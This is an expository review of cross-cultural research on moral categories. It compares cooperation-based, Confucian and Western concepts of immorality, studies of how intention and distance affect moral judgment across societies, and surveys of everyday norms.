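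| Site | Good person | Bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal Tanna, Vanuatu | Generous | Steals |
| Inland Tanna, Vanuatu | Hospitable | Steals |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Loving | Murders |
| Lovu, Fiji (Indian descent) | Honest | Steals |
| Yasawa, Fiji | Goes to church | Steals |
| Mauritius (Indian descent) | Speaks well | Violent |
| Marajó, Brazil | Helpful | Ignorant or arrogant |
| Kyzyl, Tyva Republic | Honest | Dishonest |

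Much of this fits Curry's theory. Over all the sites, generosity and helpfulness were the leading marks of a good person, and theft was the leading mark of a bad one. But Purzycki and colleagues could clearly match only four of the ten leading answers to the theory's seven kinds of cooperation. They could not place honesty, love, kindness, dishonesty, violence, or the use of drugs and alcohol. Curry and his colleagues had already listed honesty among the things the theory had yet to explain. They could add an eighth kind of cooperation for it, since people who lie are hard to cooperate with, but they would be doing so to fit the answers, not because game theory predicted it.

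The lists also have limits. They show what comes to mind first, and someone who names theft and violence may or may not think of them as the same kind of wrong. Purzycki grouped the translated answers himself. Most participants had also just played a game in which they could cheat for money, which might have made them think of honesty, although answers at one site were much the same without the game. The lists are still useful for checking results from another method. The Hadza reacted less strongly than Americans to pictures of violations of care, but love came first among the virtues in their lists and murder came first among the vices.

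### Whether anything moral lies outside cooperation

Several critics of the 60-society study argued that universal approval of cooperation does not show that morality consists only of cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom gave the example of hitting people, which he expects every community to consider wrong but which none of the seven values covers. Curry and his colleagues answered that harm is not a basic moral category. They argued that people condemn an unprovoked punch because it is uncooperative, approve of punishment and self-defense because they help cooperation, and are neutral about some fights between rivals. This contradicts the view that harm is the common core of morality. The eight-site study gives Bloom some support, since "violent" was among the leading answers even though no context had been described.

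Bloom also mentioned sex and the treatment of the dead. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban mentioned the Hindu ban on killing cows, which they think leaves people and cattle hungrier. Curry and his colleagues replied that Hindus may see the cow as a mother, as a badge of their group, as owed gratitude for its milk and labor, or as a sign of wealth and status. Any of these might be true, but each belongs under a different one of the seven values, so the theory has not predicted how Hindus classify the taboo. Shweder's scheme classifies eating beef differently from all four, as an offense against a sacred order.

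The philosopher David Wong argued that some moral ideals are more about living a worthwhile life than about cooperation. Confucians, for example, admire a mourning or greeting ritual partly for the grace with which someone performs it. Curry and his colleagues agreed that people value many things besides cooperation, but said that under their theory only the cooperative ones are moral. If that is a definition, the ethnographic record could not test this part of the theory, because any value unrelated to cooperation would be classed as non-moral.

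Proponents of the cooperation theory reply that local moral categories can be combinations of the seven types of cooperation. Alfano and colleagues call these combinations "moral molecules" and describe filial piety as a combination of family and deference. A coder reading about a dutiful Chinese son would record his care for his frail father under family and his obedience under respect. This may be a good account of why filial piety exists, but it does not follow that Chinese people think of it as two things, any more than someone who salts their food is thinking of sodium and chlorine. Because the seven elements can combine freely, a researcher can describe almost any local category after the fact, so a successful description is weak evidence that the elements are the right ones.

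Questionnaires test more directly whether people's values divide into seven types, but the results are mixed. Curry and two colleagues wrote one with a section on which matters are relevant to right and wrong and another that asks for moral judgments. *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports that in Curry and his colleagues' own study, the relevance section fitted the theory well, but the judgment section and the questionnaire as a whole did not. *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil* found that the relevance section worked in the same way for Brazilians as for Americans. *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran* notes that there is little evidence from outside the country where the theory began. Like the moral foundations questionnaires, this one cannot reveal values that are missing from the theory's list.

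*Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025) works in the other direction, starting from lists of acts said to bring divine punishment. Such lists survive from ancient Mesopotamia, Egypt and Israel, and ethnographers have recorded others in living societies. AI models grouped the acts into general categories, which human participants and other models then compared with existing frameworks. The new categories did well enough to suggest that those drawn from traditional texts can compete with those that theorists propose. They are still etic, however, because the compilers of the lists recorded only the acts and the AI models supplied the groupings.

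## The case that "morality" is itself a local category

The rival accounts of how people divide up morality, based on harm, the three ethics, the moral foundations or cooperation, all assume that people everywhere set some rules apart as moral and treat the rest as manners, law, religion or taste. The philosopher Edouard Machery accepts that people everywhere have norms, or rules about what one ought to do. In *Delineating the Moral Domain* (2012), he asks whether singling out some of them as moral is part of human psychology or a cultural invention. His 2018 book chapter, "Morality: A Historical Invention", argues that it is an invention.

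Classical China is the usual example. The Confucian term *li* covers ritual, ceremony, etiquette and custom, along with much that an English speaker would call morals, and the early texts do not separate them. The philosopher Henry Rosemont argued in 1976 that the early Confucians, who wrote a great deal about how to live, had no distinct concept of a moral act, and he didn't think they were worse off for it. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggested in 1958 that the modern Western moral "ought" is left over from a time when people thought of right conduct as obedience to divine law. If she was right, there is no reason to expect the same category among people who never thought of right conduct that way.

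The claim that morality is a local category goes further than Haidt's claim that the moral domain is wider in some places than in others. In a society that does not separate moral norms from other norms, the question of where morality ends would not apply.

### Forty years of definitions

If moral norms were a distinct kind, one might expect somebody to be able to say what distinguishes them. *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) reviews philosophers' attempts between the 1950s and the 1980s to separate moral rules, good or bad, from legal, religious and prudential ones. One of their test cases was the Navajo, whose rules of conduct were largely egoistic, according to a 1957 study by the philosopher John Ladd. Another philosopher, William Frankena, held that nobody could say whether the Navajo had a morality without first deciding what a morality is.

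Philosophers proposed many definitions of morality. Some thought that a moral rule must outweigh every other kind of rule, that neighbors must reproach those who break it, or that those who break it must feel guilt or shame. Others restricted what moral rules could be about. Kurt Baier required them to be for the good of everyone alike, and Frankena required them to take account of how an action affects others from those people's own point of view. On Frankena's definition, Nazi ethics counts as a morality because it considers the effects on fellow Germans, but Nietzsche's ideals, on some readings, do not. No proposal won general agreement, and by the 1990s most philosophers had turned to other questions.

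The failure to find a strict definition of morality is weak evidence for Machery's thesis, because hardly any ordinary concept has one. Stich's better point is that the philosophers who said they were analyzing "our" concept of morality never explained who "we" are. He cites a study by Sydney Levine and colleagues in which Mormon, Muslim, Hindu, Jewish and secular Americans differed strikingly over which judgments they considered moral.

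Morality might instead be a natural kind, like gold, which people could pick out long before anyone knew its atomic number. Psychologists would then look for features that typical moral judgments share and other judgments lack. Stich suggests reading Turiel's test this way, as the hypothesis that universality, independence from authority, and justification by harm, justice or rights regularly occur together. Haidt's Brazilian interviews had already found the first two features without the third. So had a 1987 study in traditional Arab villages in Israel, where children said that mixed bathing and calling a teacher by his first name were wrong everywhere, whatever the authorities allowed.

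Stich and colleagues, led by Daniel Kelly, found that people do not always attribute Turiel's other features to harmful acts. Many of their participants thought that an officer should not whip a drunken sailor today but that it had been acceptable 300 years ago. When Paulo Sousa and colleagues repeated the study and asked participants to explain their answers, many mentioned the victim's consent or the usefulness of the punishment. According to Machery, about 15 to 20% of those participants treated acts such as whipping and torture as wrong only in some places or only without permission, and about half accepted harming soldiers in training if the authorities allowed it. So Turiel's features do not always occur together, but for whipping and torture most people still answered as he predicted.

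The philosopher Victor Kumar has proposed a different set of features: a moral wrong is serious, general, independent of authority and objective. Stich objects that nobody had tested all four on the same people, and that seriousness doesn't belong on the list. He would bet that most people consider turning up naked at a grandmother's funeral worse than stealing an eraser.

He guesses that "moral judgment" covers several natural kinds and that researchers will eventually drop the term. Sackris's *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* describes recent work that has led many researchers to conclude, similarly, that moral judgment is not a distinctive kind of judgment. If they are right, there is no answer to the question that divided Haidt and Turiel, whether rules about food and clothing are really moral rules. Haidt's and Turiel's findings about what people condemn would still stand.

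### Asking people which norms are moral

People might have the category without being able to define it, so Machery, Stich and Joseph Henrich devised the Moral Questionnaire to test for it. It contains 20 statements about what people in some culture think, such as that fair-skinned people should wear sunscreen on the beach, or that a tribe should punish thieves by cutting off their hands. Participants say how far they agree, and then whether their own judgment is moral or of some other kind.

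The researchers look at how the answers to the second question correlate. If people distinguish moral from non-moral norms, the statements should fall into two main clusters, perhaps with smaller clusters inside them. Three or more main clusters would count against the distinction, as would two clusters so unlike the Western pair that it made no sense to call either of them "moral".

In his 2018 chapter, Machery reported that Americans drew a sharp line between moral and non-moral norms, while Indian participants did not seem to draw one. His thesis predicts this result, but the questionnaire includes the word "moral", and he had noted earlier that Hindi seems to have no translation for it. Anyone who answered in Hindi must have been responding to a word with a related meaning, and muddled answers may just reflect a confusing question.

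Machery also asks whether the category affects how people behave. He describes an experiment by Chiara Lisciandra and colleagues in which Dutch participants rated how wrong various acts were, first in private and later in front of others who were secretly working for the researchers. People shifted toward the group's opinion on every kind of act, but less on acts that the researchers had classed as moral, such as rape. Machery suggests repeating the experiment with the categories that participants themselves produce, to see whether people also resist pressure more on acts they class as moral.

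### Spitting and killing

Most of the evidence from outside the West concerns the Chinese phrase *bu daode*, the usual translation of "immoral". *Immorality East and West*, by Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, compared the two expressions in three studies. In the first, 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. Killing was among the ten most common kinds of answer in both Western cities, but the mainland Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Many of them mentioned spitting in the street, an answer Western students hardly ever gave.

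The researchers then tested whether the Chinese students just hadn't thought of murder. They gave 26 of the common answers to another 480 students and asked them to label each act "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70% called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11% of the Canadians and Australians. Only 42% in Beijing called killing a person immoral, compared with 81% of the Canadians and Australians. The other 58% in Beijing all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" for killing.

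The third study, with 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese, tested what distinguishes immoral acts from other wrongs. Participants labeled the same 26 acts and rated on six-point scales how harmful and how uncivilized each one was.

| | Americans | Mainland Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| How much more harmful "immoral" acts were than other wrongs | 1.65 points | 0.36 points |
| How much more uncivilized they were | 0.69 points | 0.84 points |
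| Correlation between an act's harmfulness and how many people called it immoral | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Correlation between its incivility and how many people called it immoral | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Turiel argued that people who disagree about the widow who eats fish share a principle and differ over the facts. That reply doesn't work here, because the two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful (a correlation of 0.80).

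Buchtel and colleagues attribute the results to China's Confucian tradition, in which people show good character through everyday courtesy, while the law deals with criminals. Murder may have seemed too extreme for a word about character. A more recent cause may also be the rules China's Ministry of Education issued in 2006, which require schools to produce citizens with "public morality and civilized behavior and customs". Students may therefore have learned the word *daode* in lessons that also covered not littering. There is also no single Confucian morality that could explain the whole region. Takamatsu, Park and Matsuo (2024), in *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries*, argue that China built its moral life around filial piety, while Japan put more weight on loyalty and on not troubling strangers in public.

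### Four Chinese words for one English word

Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, had about 350 Americans, mainland Chinese and Lithuanians list at least five behaviors each. In each country, some people listed immoral behaviors and others listed "uncultured" ones (*bu wenming* in Chinese). The table shows how many of the most common answers appeared on both lists.

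| Language | Shared in the top 3 | Shared in the top 10 | Shared in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Lithuanian | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| English | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Being loud, littering and spitting topped the Chinese lists of both immoral and uncultured acts. Among Americans, 82% of those asked for immoral acts mentioned killing, while those asked for uncultured acts mentioned swearing, farting and picking one's nose. Each list came from only 49 to 65 people, and "uncultured" is a slightly odd word in English, where it can also describe someone who never goes to the theater. Even so, the Chinese results agree with those of Buchtel and colleagues. Calling an act immoral in English distinguishes it from bad manners, but calling it *bu daode* in Chinese does not seem to.

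The researchers then tried two other Chinese phrases, in case one was a better translation. They asked 52 people for examples of *bu lunli*, roughly "contrary to proper human relations", and 58 for examples of *bu hefa*, "unlawful". Answers to *bu lunli* tended to concern the family, such as adultery and unfilial conduct, and only two of the ten most common were also among the American top ten for "immoral". *Bu hefa* shared four with the American list: killing, stealing, cheating and rape. So the closest match to the American idea of immorality was the Chinese word for illegality. This may be a coincidence, since laws everywhere cover the worst acts, but it is also what one would expect if Anscombe was right that the Western idea of morality grew out of an idea of law. Either way, Chinese speakers seem to use separate words for public conduct, personal relations and crime, where English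 speakers can use "immoral" for offenses of all three kinds.

### Whether the difference is only in the words

*Bu daode* may be a milder word than "immoral", and Chinese speakers may have much the same category as Americans without having a single word for it. Similarly, English speakers asked to list rude acts would not mention murder, but that wouldn't show that they lack a concept that covers it. Buchtel (2023), in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality*, recalls that a mistaken translation was the first explanation she thought of.

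Her team had checked the translation. Of 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong who translated "immoral" into Chinese, 15 wrote *bu daode*, and another 31 all preferred it to a word closer to "evil". *Bu daode* is therefore the accepted translation, though perhaps only because bilingual people learn the pairing from dictionaries and schoolbooks. The researchers also point out that Hong Kong students answered the same Chinese question as mainland students, yet their lists correlated with the Western ones. The Chinese phrase alone did not determine the answers, but people in Hong Kong and Beijing may simply use it differently, just as "pants" means one thing in London and another in New York.

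Dranseika and colleagues say they would be content with the modest conclusion that *daode* does not mean "morality", but they think their results also bear on concepts. Anthropologists and psychologists have long used lists like theirs to study how people represent categories, which is a fair defense of the method. But such a list shows the structure of the concept the word names, and cannot show whether people have other concepts that they don't use the word for.

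A better test would leave out the word "immoral" and its translations. Researchers could write acts on cards and ask people to sort them into piles however seems natural. If only the words differ, Chinese and American piles should look alike, with murder, theft and assault together and loud talk and queue-jumping elsewhere. If the category is local, Chinese participants might instead sort acts by public conduct, family and crime, with no broader group that separates family and crime from manners. Researchers could also test bilingual people in both languages. Someone who sorts the cards the same way in Chinese and English but uses *bu daode* and "immoral" for different acts has one set of concepts and two vocabularies. People asked to make piles will make them even if the groupings mean little to them, so researchers would still need Machery's question about pressure to show that the piles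 matter.

Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) avoided the word in a different way. They gave each of 566 students at a university in Shenyang, in northeastern China, three short stories from a set of 21. For each story, they asked whether the act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the student's own society and the people the student respected saw nothing wrong with it, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. They counted a yes to all three questions as a "strong normative conviction".

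The highest figures were for laughing at a disabled person (95%) and killing a squirrel (91%). The Chinese students thus treated cruelty as wrong everywhere, even though Chinese speakers seldom mention harm when asked for *bu daode* acts. This favors the view that the earlier studies found a difference between words. But spitting, which Turiel's scheme would normally class as only a breach of convention, came next at 87%, ahead of cheating in an exam (72%) and cursing (67%). The study had no American group for comparison, and 84% of the participants were women. A defender of Turiel could also argue that the students may have seen spitting as really harming others, since they thought it disregarded other people's interests (5.7 on a seven-point scale).

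The researchers also asked how far each of six reasons applied to each act. Across all the stories, judging an act uncivilized predicted strong conviction best (a coefficient of 0.51), followed by judging that it caused suffering (0.31). The effect of unfairness could have been due to chance. The students also rated laughing at a disabled person and killing a squirrel very high for incivility, and higher than for suffering. *Bu wenming* ("uncivilized") may therefore be close to a general term of blame, which would predict condemnation of almost anything. If so, the result does not show that civility is to Chinese morality what harm is to Western morality.

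One result suggests a moral category missing from the researchers' list. Of the students who read about someone who did not visit their parents, 68% thought this would be wrong everywhere, but none of the six listed reasons seemed to fit. The highest-rated reason, suffering, averaged 4.3 out of seven, and disloyalty to relatives and friends averaged only 2.5. For someone who thinks in terms of filial duty, not visiting them may be wrong just because they are one's parents.

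### The vocabulary people use to judge

Translation is only part of the difficulty, because researchers in most moral psychology experiments ask for a very general verdict, whatever the language. In *Thick Concepts and the Moral Brain*, the sociologist Gabriel Abend (2011) objects that psychologists and neuroscientists have studied judgments about what is right, appropriate or permissible and neglected concepts such as dignity, cruelty, pettiness, exploitation and fanaticism. He calls the first kind of concept thin and the second thick, a distinction he takes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. He doesn't think a few more experiments would fill the gap, because thick concepts challenge the idea of a hardwired, universal moral capacity in a way that thin ones do not.

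Infants might be born ready to disapprove of some things, but nobody could be born with the concept of exploitation, which requires some idea of work, pay and what one person may ask of another. Honor similarly depends on who counts as an equal and whose opinion matters. If people in different societies grow up with different concepts of this kind, and use them for most of their moral judgments, a universal capacity to judge things "wrong" would explain only a small part of moral life. According to *Thick concepts and their role in moral psychology*, people discuss moral issues mostly in thick terms rather than thin ones. A neighbor who hears that a man has hit his father is more likely to call him a brute, or ungrateful, than to say that his conduct was impermissible.

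A universalist can reply that a thick concept is a description with a thin verdict attached. On this view, calling a son unfilial means that he has failed in his duties to his parents and that this is bad. Cultures would supply the descriptions, and human nature the verdict. Williams and others doubted that the two parts can be cleanly separated. They thought that an outsider who had only the description would not know how to apply the concept to new cases, because the cases seem alike only to someone who understands why they matter. An English reader who knows the definition of "unfilial" might not guess that it applies to a son who goes to a party while in mourning. The same reader might do much better after being told why mourning matters, so outsiders can learn the concept, though not from a definition alone.

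Abend's complaint also applies more to some research than to the rest. It fits experiments that scan participants' brains while asking them whether an act is permissible. It does not fit Shweder's interviews, in which Hindus gave their reasons in their own terms. It only partly fits the newer moral foundations questionnaire, which asks about compassion and chastity but uses thick words chosen by the researchers.

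### Good and bad in every language

The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has looked for words with an exact equivalent in every language, and her findings offer universalists some support. Machery reports her view that every language has words for "good" and "bad", and words that function like "ought". Some languages lack words for "right" and "wrong", and some lack a word for "moral".

Machery counts this as evidence for his view. He argues that if the moral domain were a basic part of the human mind, every language would have a word for it, as every language has words for good and bad. The argument has some force, since it is odd for people to have no name for something that supposedly organizes their social life. But people can make distinctions they have no words for, and the Shenyang students held that cruelty was wrong in every country without anyone mentioning *daode*.

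Another universalist answer starts from what moral rules are for. Buchtel is sympathetic to a theory by Léo Fitouchi and colleagues that people condemn gluttony, drunkenness and other lapses of self-control because they expect undisciplined people to be bad at cooperating. That would explain why a word about coarse character and a word about serious harm came to seem like translations of each other, but it would not make them one category. When Buchtel's team asked people how they would explain to a child why various acts were wrong, Americans repeatedly cited harm, even for disgusting acts, which they said harmed the person doing them. Chinese participants talked about character, and in Hong Kong the most common objection even to harmful acts was that they were disrespectful. Buchtel remarks that if Western theorists can reduce every moral norm to harm, Chinese laypeople might equally reduce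 them all to a lack of respect.

The words for good and bad matter because they let people from different societies contradict each other. But people also call harvests, knives and weather bad, so these words do not separate morality from everything else that people evaluate. They also do not determine how a society groups its wrongs. A society whose language has words for "good", "bad" and "ought" might class spitting with murder or with picking one's nose. A visitor who learned only that local people thought an act was bad would not know whether they would still object if nobody was hurt, accept an apology, or excuse a foreigner.

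## Whether societies judge the same acts alike: intention, distance and everyday conduct

Researchers can also compare how societies judge particular acts, whatever categories people use. They tell people in several places the same story, change one detail at a time, and see whether the judgment changes. The theories make different predictions about some of these details. If people everywhere compare acts with a template in which an intentional agent damages a victim, as Schein and Gray think, an accident should seem less wrong than a deliberate act in every society and for every kind of wrong. If Turiel is right, people should judge a moral wrong the same way wherever it happened and whether or not someone in authority approved.

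### The man who took the wrong bag

Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, studied how intentions affect moral judgment among 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza, Himba livestock herders in Namibia, and people in Yasawa, Fiji, who fish and grow crops. The other two were in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a farming village in Ukraine.

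In the stories, a man takes someone else's bag, hits someone, poisons a village well or eats a food that local custom forbids. In some versions he does it on purpose. In others he does it by accident; for example, he mistakes the bag for his own, or trips and strikes the other person as he falls. A third set leaves out his intention but gives him a motive, such as seeing something expensive in the bag, or a reason not to act, such as seeing that it holds nothing of value. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him.

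Motive and intention had similar effects, so the researchers combined them. Overall, the more deliberate version of a story multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five. Based on their estimates of how much societies varied, the odds would be multiplied by about three in a society one standard deviation below the average and by about eight in one a standard deviation above it.

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the data in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*. They scored each society from 0 to 1 for "kinship intensity", which is high where clans, cousin marriage and jointly owned land shape people's lives. The table shows the gap between people's judgments of deliberate and accidental acts in the societies with the lowest and highest scores.

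| Society | Kinship intensity | Gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.01 | 1.35 |
| Storozhnitsa, Ukraine | 0.09 | 1.80 |
| Sursurunga, Papua New Guinea | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Yasawa, Fiji | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The two Western samples had the largest gaps of the ten. On Yasawa and among the Himba, the overall gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

Intention also mattered more for some acts than for others. It multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 20 for theft and by 7 for poisoning the well, but by only 1.5 for eating forbidden food, an increase that could be due to chance. This variation is weaker evidence against a single template for all wrongs than it appears, because people in the societies with low kinship intensity judged even deliberate eating quite leniently, which left little blame to remove when the eating was accidental. The societies differed most over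 theft and hardly at all over food.

The researchers then asked about a man who hits someone for various reasons. In every society where they asked, people blamed him less, and often not at all, if he was defending himself or needed to get past the other man to put out a fire. In Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, people praised him for defending himself. Societies disagreed more about insanity and honest mistakes, such as trying to break up a fight when the two people were only playing. Insanity and honest mistakes largely excused him in the two Western samples but not at all on Yasawa. No society excused a man who sincerely believed, against his community's view, that it was good to hit a weak person to toughen him up.

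### How to read the answers from Yasawa

The result from Yasawa has attracted the most comment, because it seems to describe people who don't care whether a man meant to poison a well. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) doubts that notions such as "bad person" and "on purpose" are similar enough across the ten societies for their numerical answers to be compared. He notes that people on Yasawa gave every act about the same mild rating, and suspects they thought they were supposed to point to the middle of the scale. He also mentions earlier fieldwork in which villagers found it more acceptable to steal from tourist resorts than from one another. The thief in the story robs a stranger, and nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else, so the story may have made people think of the resorts.

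People's habits in using the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the same participants made allowances for self-defense and for the fire. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2016), in *Cultural variation in the mitigation of moral judgments*, found a more specific answer in the study's supplementary results. People on Yasawa tended to think that deliberate wrongs were worse than accidental ones and deserved more punishment, but also that a man's reputation would suffer more if he had acted less deliberately. Barrett and colleagues had combined the three ratings, which were correlated across the whole sample, so on Yasawa the differences largely cancelled out. Mercier wonders whether people there value competence more than good will. If so, someone who poisons a well by mistake might seem a worse neighbor than someone who did it for a reason.

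A later experiment by Rita Anne McNamara and colleagues also suggests that the result isn't limited to one survey. Indigenous Fijians again gave more weight to outcomes than to intentions, although they considered failed attempts to harm somewhat bad. When the researchers first prompted them to think about thoughts, they gave intentions more weight. In parts of the Pacific, people consider it improper to speculate about other people's thoughts, which may be why Fijians often don't take intentions into account even though they can.

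In a comment under Sperber's post, Barrett accepted that some or all of the variation might come from differences in how people understood the stories. He wrote that his team could either study many societies or understand a few in depth, and had chosen to study many. Thom Scott-Phillips, another commenter, asked how the team could then be confident that moral judgments vary, and not just answers to the questions. Barrett's concession weakens the claim that moral judgments vary, at least for societies where nobody has repeated the experiment.

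### Strict rules in otherwise lenient societies

Curtin and colleagues think that strong kinship leads people to disregard intentions. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, both clans may agree about what happened, but each will believe its own side about whether he meant to. A rule that ignores intent gives them less to fight over. They searched ethnographies for such rules and found clear evidence of them, mostly for killings, in 16 of the 38 societies with enough information. The Suku of Congo, for example, demanded two slaves as compensation for a death, whether or not it was an accident.

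In the story experiment, kinship intensity made no difference to how harshly people judged deliberate wrongs, but people in societies with more intense kinship tended to judge accidents more harshly. The pattern is not consistent, since the Himba have less intense kinship than the Sursurunga but showed no clear effect of intention. Ten societies are also very few for separating the effect of kinship from the effects of their other differences.

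A rule about compensation may not reflect what people think about blame. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Barrett himself and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe argue against ranking societies by how much they care about mental states. They think people everywhere consider intentions in some situations and disregard them in others. American adults without legal training consider intentions when they judge reckless driving but not when they judge speeding. These adults also think the victim of an accident should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm, but they reserve punitive damages for conduct that outrages them. A Suku payment might be closer to compensation than to punitive damages.

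The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch describe a similar contrast in Madagascar in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015). Malagasy people believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. But someone who kills a neighbor's chicken by accident only has to apologize and replace it, while someone who kills it on purpose has to face a village assembly. Astuti and Bloch argue that people fully understand the difference between an ignorant couple and a guilty one, but are also thinking about the more troubling question of what incest would do to their society.

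Barrett and Saxe claim that most of the variation in how much attention people pay to mental states lies between situations within a society, not between societies. Their examples make this plausible, but the figures from the ten societies do not establish it. The effect of intention varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between the four kinds of act (0.25). Barrett and Saxe also cite a larger figure, 0.64, but it measures how far societies disagreed about which acts were worse, regardless of intent, so it is not evidence about attention to mental states.

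The original finding should therefore be stated more modestly. No society in the study disregarded a person's reasons altogether, so Schein and Gray may be right that intention is part of what makes an act seem wrong everywhere. But societies differed in how far an honest mistake excused someone, especially for theft, and Western participants were the most forgiving. Psychologists who had studied only Westerners would have overestimated how much intention matters to people in general.

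In *Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures*, Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana (2025) combined data from 23 countries on dilemmas in which someone harms one person for the greater good. People generally approved more if the act did not require physical force, but the difference was smaller in "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them.

### Long ago, far away and with permission

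Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked questions like Turiel's of 237 adults in five small-scale societies, including Yasawa, and in Storozhnitsa and urban California. Their seven stories described plain harms and injustices, such as a man beating his wife without provocation, raping a stranger, or bribing a witness so that an innocent person is punished.

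Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing first that a local authority had said it was "not bad", then that it had happened long ago, and finally that it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people thought the acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. Approval by an authority clearly softened their judgments in four societies. In the other three, the effect was in the same direction but weaker, and may have been due to chance.

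Ratings changed most in Storozhnitsa and least on Yasawa, in Fiji. The Californians fell in between, although the emphasis on human rights in liberal democracies might lead one to expect them to apply universal standards more firmly than Fijian villagers. Fessler and colleagues had predicted on evolutionary grounds that condemnation would weaken with distance. Someone who condemns a neighbor may deter him and win a reputation as a good partner, but gains little by condemning a person long dead.

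When people rated an act in a distant society, they may instead have been reporting what the people there would think of it. Fessler and colleagues reply that distance would then have softened judgments of every story equally, whereas its effect varied considerably. Cheating a stranger in the market was among the acts least affected by distance and authority in Storozhnitsa, and among the most affected in California. This reply isn't very strong, since a participant might well believe that people in the past tolerated wife-beating but not theft. The scale may also have exaggerated the effect. Anyone who had already answered "extremely bad" could only move to a milder rating, so even careless answers would have made the acts look less bad the second time.

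How far this counts against Turiel's view depends on what it means to think a wrong is universal. If it means thinking the act equally bad everywhere, people in all seven societies failed to treat plain cases of harm as universal. If it means thinking the act wrong everywhere, the results fit his view fairly well, because people generally still thought the acts bad, just less so. Turiel's yes-or-no questions could not have detected this difference, so they made moral rules look more absolute than people seem to feel they are.

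People judged acts less harshly when they were set in other places or periods, but in the earlier experiment they made no allowance for a man whose personal beliefs differed from those of his community. Perhaps people make allowances for a society's standards more readily than for an individual's, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

### Kissing in a job interview

Those experiments mostly concerned serious wrongs. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) covers conduct that is seldom punished. It reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 behaviors, such as singing, crying, flirting and eating, in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library and a bus. Each person rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale of appropriateness.

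Societies agreed closely on which combinations were more or less appropriate, and ratings varied far more between situations than between societies. The researchers also asked what the main problem would be for someone who disapproved of each combination. They split the societies into two halves according to whether people gave more priority to protecting individuals or to holding groups together, and compared the answers.

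| Objection | Example | Correlation between the two halves | Share of the variation that the behavior alone did not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulgar | Kissing in a job interview | 0.96 | 9% |
| Inconsiderate | Laughing out loud in a library | 0.92 | 60% |
| Lacks sense | Reading a newspaper at the movies | 0.88 | 79% |

People in both groups of societies saw vulgarity as part of the behavior itself, and inconsiderateness as depending largely on where the behavior happens. This is some of the best evidence that people in different societies object to the same acts for the same reasons. But participants chose from the researchers' short list of reasons, which left out disrespect for authority and disloyalty, and combining dozens of societies into two groups can hide differences within each group. The participants were 27 years old on average, more than half were students, and nearly all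 answered online. Many of the situations also involve institutions, such as libraries and job interviews, that have spread around the world along with their rules, so Hadza foragers, for example, might not agree as closely with Swedes about them.

Societies differed mainly in how permissive they were overall. To explain this, the researchers used nine dilemmas in which participants had to choose between two wrongs, such as causing someone pain and being disloyal to one's kin. Average scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia, where people put the most weight on the group, to 1.3 in Sweden, where they put the most on the individual. This dimension accounted for 57% of the differences in overall permissiveness. The estimated difference in permissiveness between societies as far apart as Ethiopia and Sweden was about 0.9 points on the six-point scale. The more individualistic societies were especially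 tolerant of vulgar behavior, and less so of inconsiderate behavior. The researchers chose the dimension in advance, so other dimensions could explain some of the remaining differences.

Eriksson and colleagues also compared their results with a survey from 2000 to 2003. The ranking of acts had hardly changed in 20 years, but people had become slightly more accepting of crying in all 22 societies compared, and slightly less accepting of flirting and arguing in more than 80% of them. The researchers had expected vulgar behavior to become more acceptable as concern for purity declined, but people had become stricter about it. They suggest that people may now object to vulgarity because it offends others, which Schein and Gray would count as harm. If so, an act can move from one moral category to another while its place in the ranking barely changes.

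### Order, reasons and severity

People in these studies agree most closely about which acts are worse than others, at least for everyday conduct. They agree less closely about serious wrongs. In the ten-society experiment, which compared four kinds of act, the differences between acts that were common to all the societies had a variance of 0.85, and those specific to each society had a variance of 0.64. People agreed much more about how to rank excuses for hitting someone, where the figures were 3.13 and 0.73.

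People also use many of the same features to judge an act, including whether it was intentional, done in self-defense or happened nearby. They agree less about how much each feature counts, and least about how severe to be. In the intention stories, overall severity varied more between the ten societies (1.05) than anything else the researchers let vary. This difference is also the hardest to interpret, because a society where people avoid the ends of a rating scale will look lenient.

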